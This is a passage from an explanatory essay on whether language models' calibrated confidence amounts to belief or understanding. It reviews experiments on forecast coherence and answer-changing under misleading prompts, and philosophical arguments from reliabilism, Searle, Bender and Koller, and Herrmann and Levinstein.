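Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person asking for the forecast. One mentioned having had coffee that morning, and another a phone battery at 70%. Others expressed fear or optimism about the share. In another, the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of these notes made GPT-OSS significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The gut feeling and the optimistic note had the largest effects. They tested the notes only on GPT-OSS, so other models may respond differently.

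A forecaster who raises the probability of an event can remain coherent by lowering the probability of its opposite. But suggesting a figure of 70% for each may raise both estimates. For example, someone who initially gives a rise and a fall a 50% chance each might move both estimates to 55%, for a total of 110%.

Relevant information could also make forecasts less coherent. GPT-OSS's forecasts became much less coherent when it received a recent headline about the company or instructions on how to make the forecast. A count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made them more coherent.

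In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) tested six models on seven text classification tasks. They added a false claim that an authority favoured another answer, a question suggesting an alternative, or a misleading remark within the text. They recorded how often the model changed its answer, giving more weight to changes made with high confidence. Accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on questions where models rarely changed their answers, and much lower where they changed them frequently.

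Jawad and Caragea used this pattern to reduce a model's confidence in answers that changed easily. The average calibration error fell from 23 points to 7. Their method also fits two numbers to a set of labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary recalibration.

Changing an answer under pressure can be reasonable. Someone who is unsure of an answer has good reason to reconsider it on hearing that an encyclopaedia disagrees, while someone who knows the subject well has less. A model that keeps its answer on the questions it gets right and changes it on the ones it gets wrong may therefore be responding sensibly. Accepting a false remark about whether two sentences contradict each other is harder to justify, because the model can check the remark by reading the sentences.

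Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of weakness before anyone objects. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define a belief's stability as

stability of P = share of the other statements x that the model does not reject for which P(P | x) stays above a threshold.

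Suppose there are 200 other statements that a model doesn't reject. If it takes each of them as given, one at a time, and its belief stays above the threshold for 150 of them, the stability is 0.75.

Dies and colleagues studied 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used probes to estimate the probabilities. At most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities they checked were exactly coherent, but most were close. Making a set coherent typically took a correction of 1.5 points per probability for statements about cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

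They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user object to each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. However, the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, and in one the less stable beliefs clearly moved less. The measure also counted any change in probability as movement, including a rise in the model's support for its original answer. The results are therefore suggestive but weak evidence that stability predicts how a model responds to objections.

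### People fail these tests too

People are often incoherent as well. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked people how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win various US states. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 25 points. When GPT-5 answered in the role of people similar to the participants, the difference was less than a hundredth of a point.

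Li and colleagues compare their results with support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. It predicts that people's estimates for a claim and its opposite add up to about 100%, while those for three or more exhaustive possibilities add up to more. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, which fits this pattern, but Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to only 71%. People also sometimes rate two claims together as more likely than one of them alone, which breaks the same rule as rating "Lima is the capital of Peru" above "Lima is a capital city".

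The people in these experiments knew what it means to win a state, yet they gave incoherent probabilities, so incoherence doesn't prove a lack of understanding. It shows only that someone didn't use the relation between two questions when answering them. They may not know the relation or may not have thought of it.

One way to tell a lapse from a lack of understanding is to make the relation between the questions obvious. A person who sees that they gave one candidate 70% and the other 55% can usually tell that something is wrong. GPT-OSS likewise became almost perfectly coherent when it was given all the questions together, so its earlier failures seem more like lapses than ignorance of what the questions mean. If a system kept rejecting both a claim and its negation when shown them side by side, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacks understanding.

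GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates were more consistent with each other than people's, but a system can achieve this by recognising that the events are opposites and subtracting one probability from 100%. That takes some inferential understanding, but not much knowledge of elections.

The failures that Haller and colleagues found are harder to excuse by pointing to people's mistakes. Someone who speaks only English can't judge a statement in French, but we can't infer from this how well they understand English. But when English speakers find the word order of "In France, Paris is" strange, they still know what the sentence claims and are no less sure that it is true.

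## Does reliable confidence amount to belief or understanding?

Philosophers disagree about what a system that passed all these tests would still lack. Its probabilities would match how often claims are true, on unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones, and would stay consistent when someone reworded or negated the claims. Some of the philosophers' arguments are older than language models and concern people who are reliably right without knowing why.

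### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour described a clairvoyant named Norman, whose story Beddor (2026) retells in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. Norman's hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having this power. When he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, he believes it. BonJour considers this belief irrational because Norman either thinks without reason that he is clairvoyant or, as far as he can tell, has no way of knowing where the president is.

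Keith Lehrer's example is closer to the case of a machine. In Beddor's version, a surgeon secretly gives a patient called Truetemp an accurate thermometer, connected to a device in his brain that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without ever checking.

Both stories are objections to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop the theory, replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. A clairvoyant adult would have noticed that he had beliefs he couldn't explain and that they usually turned out to be true. Norman has noticed no such pattern, so he should conclude that he isn't clairvoyant. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who believes through clairvoyance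 that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice that evidence is missing, and Beddor is inclined to think his belief is justified.

Jack Lyons looks instead at where the ability came from. He thinks a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system, such as eyesight, that developed through learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant didn't develop that way. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing reliabilist replies fail, but proposes another that also relies on evidence against the belief.

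On Lyons's account, it would matter how a language model came to be calibrated. Its word probabilities come from learning, within limits set by its design, so they are somewhat like eyesight. A temperature correction that an engineer adds afterwards is more like Truetemp's implant, even if it makes the final probabilities more accurate.

The Norman and Truetemp stories show that someone can be reliable without any insight into their own reliability. But Norman knows what a president is, and Truetemp knows what a temperature is. Both stories presuppose a believer who understands the belief, and the only question is whether the belief is justified. With a language model, it is also unclear whether there is a believer.

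### When is a degree of confidence justified?

Reliabilists originally wrote about beliefs that a person either has or lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes attempts to extend reliabilism to credences, which are degrees of belief. One proposal is that a credence is justified if it comes from a calibrated process.

Requiring a good Brier score instead would be unfair to people who have good reason to be unsure. Someone who sees a vague shape that might be a horse may be right to be 60% confident that it is one. If such judgements are correct 60% of the time, their average Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

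Goldman objects that the calibration proposal is too easy to satisfy. If 70% of a person's opinions are true, they can become calibrated by holding each with 70% confidence, even without a good reason for that figure in most cases. Jeff Dunn replies that we should also check how the process that produced the opinions would have done in similar situations. If the 70% was a coincidence, the calibration would disappear there. This test rules out luck, but an ignorant person could still pass it. Someone who gets all their opinions from a newspaper that is dependably right 70% of the time, and holds each with 70% confidence, would stay calibrated in similar situations too.

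Weng Hong Tang requires a credence to be based on some ground, such as how a shape looks, and to match the objective probability that the claim is true given that ground. Richard Pettigrew argues that a calibration rule that accounts for a person's evidence amounts to the same requirement. Like the theorems about ignorant forecasters, this debate suggests that calibration has little value unless we also consider what information the forecasts use.

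### Treating oneself as a thermometer

People use one another as instruments. If a friend is usually right about train times, their word is evidence about when the train leaves, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs in the same way. White considers a rule, without fully endorsing it, on which a person who reaches a conclusion should be as confident in it as they previously expected to be reliable:

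confidence in the conclusion = Σ P(my reliability is r) × r.

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test this rule with a story about an anaesthetist called Anton. He studies a patient's records and correctly concludes that the right dose is B, not A. The hospital chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and doctors who eat them are right only 60% of the time. By the rule, if Anton is sure the chef is telling the truth, he should be 60% confident in dose B. If he thinks there is an even chance that the chef is joking, and expects to be right 90% of the time without the mushrooms, his confidence should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75%.

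Sliwa and Horowitz object that the rule leaves out the evidence about the patient. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna misreads the same records, chooses dose A and hears the same confession. Under the rule, she should be 60% confident in dose A, and she counts as just as rational as Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz think a rational person must also respond correctly to the medical evidence. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that people can't consistently treat their reasoning purely as an instrument while being unsure what rationality requires of them.

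The rule can still produce calibrated confidence. If 100 doctors really had eaten such mushrooms and all followed it, about 60 would be right, and all 100 would be 60% confident. A language model can be calibrated in the same way by using its success rate for each type of question as its confidence. But the rule gives Anton and Anna the same number, so someone has to look at the patient's records to tell their answers apart.

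### Knowledge and understanding

Even if reliable confidence were enough for knowledge, it might not be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing little about why it is raining or what rain is. Understanding usually involves seeing how things are connected.

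Calibration scores treat a subject as a list of separate statements, each true or false. Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that understanding a subject can't consist only of true beliefs, because science also relies on models, idealisations and distortions. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a model in which the molecules take up no space. Someone who understands gases knows that this is false, and also knows when it is safe to reason as if it were true. The near-zero probability they give the statement would not show whether they have that skill.

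Alison Hills argues that understanding why something happened requires being able to use the connection between cause and effect, for example to explain it or to draw conclusions about similar cases. Suppose a chemist tells someone that a metal bar rusted because the air was damp. That person could be 95% confident of the explanation, and right, without being able to use it in these ways. So a system could be calibrated about explanations without understanding any of them. A better test of understanding would ask for probabilities about altered cases, such as whether the bar would have rusted in dry air or under a coat of paint. But a system could pass this too if its training text had covered those cases.

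Philosophers also disagree about what a person grasps when they understand the rust. Some think it is a set of logical relations among the person's own beliefs. If so, a system with full inferential understanding may have most of what it needs to understand the rust. Others think it is rust's dependence on damp, which exists whether or not anyone has beliefs about it. In that case, the system also needs grounding, because its internal states have to be about damp and rust.

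John Greco distinguishes the thing someone understands from the vehicle through which they understand it. A good map of Manhattan helps a person understand how the streets fit together, though the map doesn't understand anything. Likewise, a calibrated language model could help its users know and understand things without understanding anything itself.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a computer program is never enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer following a program does nothing more than he does in the room.

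No calibration result can refute or support Searle's argument, because it makes no prediction about calibration and places no limit on how good the room's answers can be. If the rulebook also had instructions for writing a percentage next to each answer, the percentages could be perfectly calibrated, and Searle still wouldn't know what they were about.

The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this would only create a second system in the man's head, one that understands Chinese although he doesn't. Better calibration wouldn't help either side, because they already agree about what the room can do and dispute only whether that is enough for understanding.

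Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument is easier to test. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from text alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islanders and copes well with small talk. But when a bear attacks one islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never learned what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

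Chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the failure is harder to produce in practice than in the story. But unlike the octopus, they were trained on text with plenty of advice about bears, and many have also been shaped by human feedback.

The octopus could also fail the islander and remain calibrated. Suppose it answers 90 questions that resemble old messages and gets 81 right, then answers 10 that contain unfamiliar words and gets one right. If it assigns 90% confidence to the familiar answers and 10% to the unfamiliar ones, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.74, just by noticing which words are new. A system trained only on text would count against Bender and Koller's argument only if it were confident and right in situations that its text didn't cover.

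Another sceptical argument is that language models can't know anything because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to track the truth about some things, partly because it helped them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that the sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow. Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the questions about reference and communicative intent on which the octopus argument depends.

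### Understanding as something a system can do

Some recent work avoids these disputes by defining understanding through abilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding as roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. It contrasts this with human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience, and says language models lack the human-like kind. It would reserve words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles.

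Functional understanding comes in degrees. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of what a sentence means, and that deeper understanding requires this system to export information to other parts of the brain. The paper's clearest example of shallow understanding is early language models such as GPT-2, which had mastered the patterns of language but struggled to use it to do things.

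On this view, calibration is one task among many, and it matters whether a model can use the information behind its probabilities for other tasks. The larger Gemma base model could use its information to choose among answer letters but could barely use it to judge whether an answer was true, so its functional understanding was limited. The lookup table of memorised answers does worse, because it fails when a question is reworded.

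*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) questions whether there is a single thing in a language model that either understands or doesn't. It compares a model to a relay of juries. Each panel leaves notes on a table, and the next panel reads some of them, with varying skill. The final verdict doesn't express the understanding of any one panel. If language models work like this, a model may have no single level of confidence. Its letter probabilities, its judgements of truth and the percentages it writes may reflect different processes that nothing has brought into agreement.

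The same work describes "indifferentists", who think it is pointless to ask whether models understand as long as their outputs are good. This view is reasonable for someone who has tested a model's confidence on the kind of question they need answered. The view is riskier when the questions change, because the source of a model's confidence affects where that confidence will fail. For instance, confidence that comes from familiar names is likely to mislead on questions about a famous person's obscure relatives.

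Searle would object that functional understanding isn't understanding. Ned Block made a more specific objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would behave intelligently, but only by looking up replies. One response is to require the right inner workings as well as the right abilities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes this approach when it considers whether a model has replaced memorised facts with a compact principle, which can't be determined from probabilities alone.

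### Whose confidence is it?

When researchers write that a model is 80% confident, they may mean that it has a credence of 80%, or only that they can extract that number from it. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about such statements.

Keeling and Street claim that scientists usually mean statements about a model's confidence literally. The statements can't be shorthand for word probabilities, because they concern things like who directed *Fight Club* rather than which word comes next. Scientists also want more than useful numbers, since many say they are trying to make models honest about their own internal states. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who warned in 2022 that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual." Someone who cared only about accurate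 numbers would have little reason to worry about this.

They claim that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. By a credence they mean a real mental state that helps to explain behaviour. They consider the argument that credences best explain some of the things models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated space, and reply that statistical patterns in text might explain these abilities too. Probes show that activations carry information about truth, but this information needn't take the form of belief. If a model had desires about various claims, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth, a probe would detect that too.

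In a newer experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations just after an answer, and the model's stated confidence changed. Something in the model therefore plays part of the causal role of a credence. But the experiment tested only what the model reported, whereas a person's credence also affects what they do, such as whether they look something up or take a bet.

Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not detect them. A stated percentage is partly a matter of chance, because the model could have produced a different one. Agreement among sampled answers depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that using the temperature from training and sampling from the full distribution can avoid this distortion, but they see no reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal a credence.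 Nakkiran and colleagues have since proposed an explanation of why these frequencies match how often a model is right, but it doesn't show that the frequencies are degrees of belief.

Word probabilities raise a different problem because they apply to words rather than claims. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it assigns the following probabilities to the next word.

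| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 55% |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 15% |
| "No" or "no" | 15% |
| "Probably" | 10% |
| "Triangle" | 5% |

The model's credence might be the probability of "Yes", which is 55%. It might be the total for all the words that mean yes, which is 70%. Or it might be that total as a share of the yes and no answers alone, which is 70/85, or 82%. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last rule ignores "Probably" along with "Triangle", although "Probably" is a sensible answer. It expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine that with the probability of the word itself. Rewording the question would also change the numbers, and there is no particular reason to think that one wording reveals what the model thinks better than another.

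These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any one measurement, but weaker reasons to doubt that the system has credences at all. Psychologists face similar difficulties with people, whose stated confidence also varies with the wording of a question.

### Could a model just imitate someone who is calibrated?

Calibration is harder to imitate than Lin and colleagues' remark may suggest. Suppose a geographer gives some answers with 90% confidence, and 90% of them are right. If a model copies that confidence but gives its own answers, and only 60% of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To be calibrated, the model has to either copy the answers too or go beyond imitation and lower its confidence to match its own accuracy.

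A model that copies a calibrated geographer's answers and confidence can be calibrated without any credence of its own about geography. This is easy when the geographer's answers are in the training text. On new questions, the model has to predict what the geographer would say and how sure they would be, which probably takes much of the geographer's knowledge. A model that imitates the geographer may therefore still have information about the world, but its stated confidence may be a prediction about the geographer rather than a credence about geography.

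An experimenter could test whether the model is imitating the geographer or reporting its own confidence by telling it that the geographer has unknowingly been relying on an atlas with a misprint. An imitator should still report 90%, because the geographer would, but a system that reports its own confidence should report less.

### What would make it a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

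*Accuracy*, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Otherwise, the model's supposed beliefs couldn't explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest optionally adding a calibration requirement to this one for claims the model couldn't possibly know. For example, a sensible credence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even would be about 50%.

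*Coherence* means that the state at least roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and stays the same when a claim is reworded. It must also extend to combinations of claims, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" must also work when the two are joined by "and". But many things besides belief are coherent, such as a list of everything that is true in a consistent novel, which obeys the laws of logic.

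*Uniformity* means that researchers can read the state in the same way for every subject. This requirement is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that stored the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another might still track the truth, but nobody could find out what it believed about a new subject.

*Use* means that the state helps determine what the model does, as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers then change the activations that seem to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that they represent it as false. If the model recommends holding a newspaper over one's head instead, it was probably using that state as a belief.

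Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets these requirements. The evidence on truth directions is encouraging for accuracy and, with some simple statements, for use. It is more mixed for uniformity and coherence, since probes often fail on new subjects and the probabilities they extract are only roughly coherent. A calibrated number that fails the requirements of coherence, uniformity and use could still help a person, but there would be little reason to call it the model's belief.

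*Are language models rational?* (2024) focuses on a different feature of belief, which is that a belief is defective if it is false, unlike a daydream. By this standard, a base model's word probabilities probably aren't beliefs about the world, because "twice" is a good prediction for how "lightning never strikes" will continue, even though the resulting sentence is false. Training that rewards correct answers comes closer to making truth the standard, so it may bring a model's answers closer to belief. But it can also make the model's probabilities less accurate as credences, as their collapse in many post-trained models shows.

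*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a less demanding, behavioural standard for belief, similar to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. On this standard, a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. Agreement among sampled answers is then close to a direct measure of belief. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample believes that it is, and high confidence accurately reports that belief. Confident errors are then false beliefs, and researchers need to explain why a model's beliefs are so often true.

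### Does all the meaning come from outside?

Every calibration score depends on people who understand the statements. They write the answer key, and they or another model decide which answers mean the same thing. People also wrote the training text and, in some experiments, labelled the examples. All the meaning may therefore seem to come from them, as the meaning of a thermometer's readings comes from the people who make and use it.

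One reply is that the answer key is used only to score the system's probabilities, not to produce them. Suppose a system rates 50 statements at 90% and another 50 at 10%, and the key shows that 45 of the first group and 5 of the second are true. If someone swapped "true" and "false" throughout the key, the system's score would become terrible, but its probabilities wouldn't change. The match with the original key still needs an explanation. If the system had divided the statements into two equal groups at random, the chance of at least 45 of the 50 true ones landing in the first group would be about one in 22 million billion. Information about which statements were true must therefore have reached the system before anyone marked its answers.

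This reply works best for the probabilities a base model gives to answer letters, because no person or program interprets the answer before the number appears. It is weaker for agreement among samples, because the judge that groups the answers helps produce the number, though it has no information about which answer is right. For a linear probe, the calibration comes from people's labels, although the labels can't supply information about new statements if the activations lack it.

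The reply also doesn't show that a calibrated system understands anything. A barometer has no understanding, yet its readings carry information about tomorrow's rain before anyone checks them against the weather.

The opposite argument is also too strong, because people depend on others for meaning too. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the difference. If Putnam's word has meaning even though he relies on experts, then relying on human writers and labellers doesn't by itself make a model's words meaningless. However, Putnam had seen trees and could have asked a botanist to point out an elm. Whether a system that has only processed text has enough of a connection to elms is a question about grounding, and the system's calibration doesn't affect the answer.
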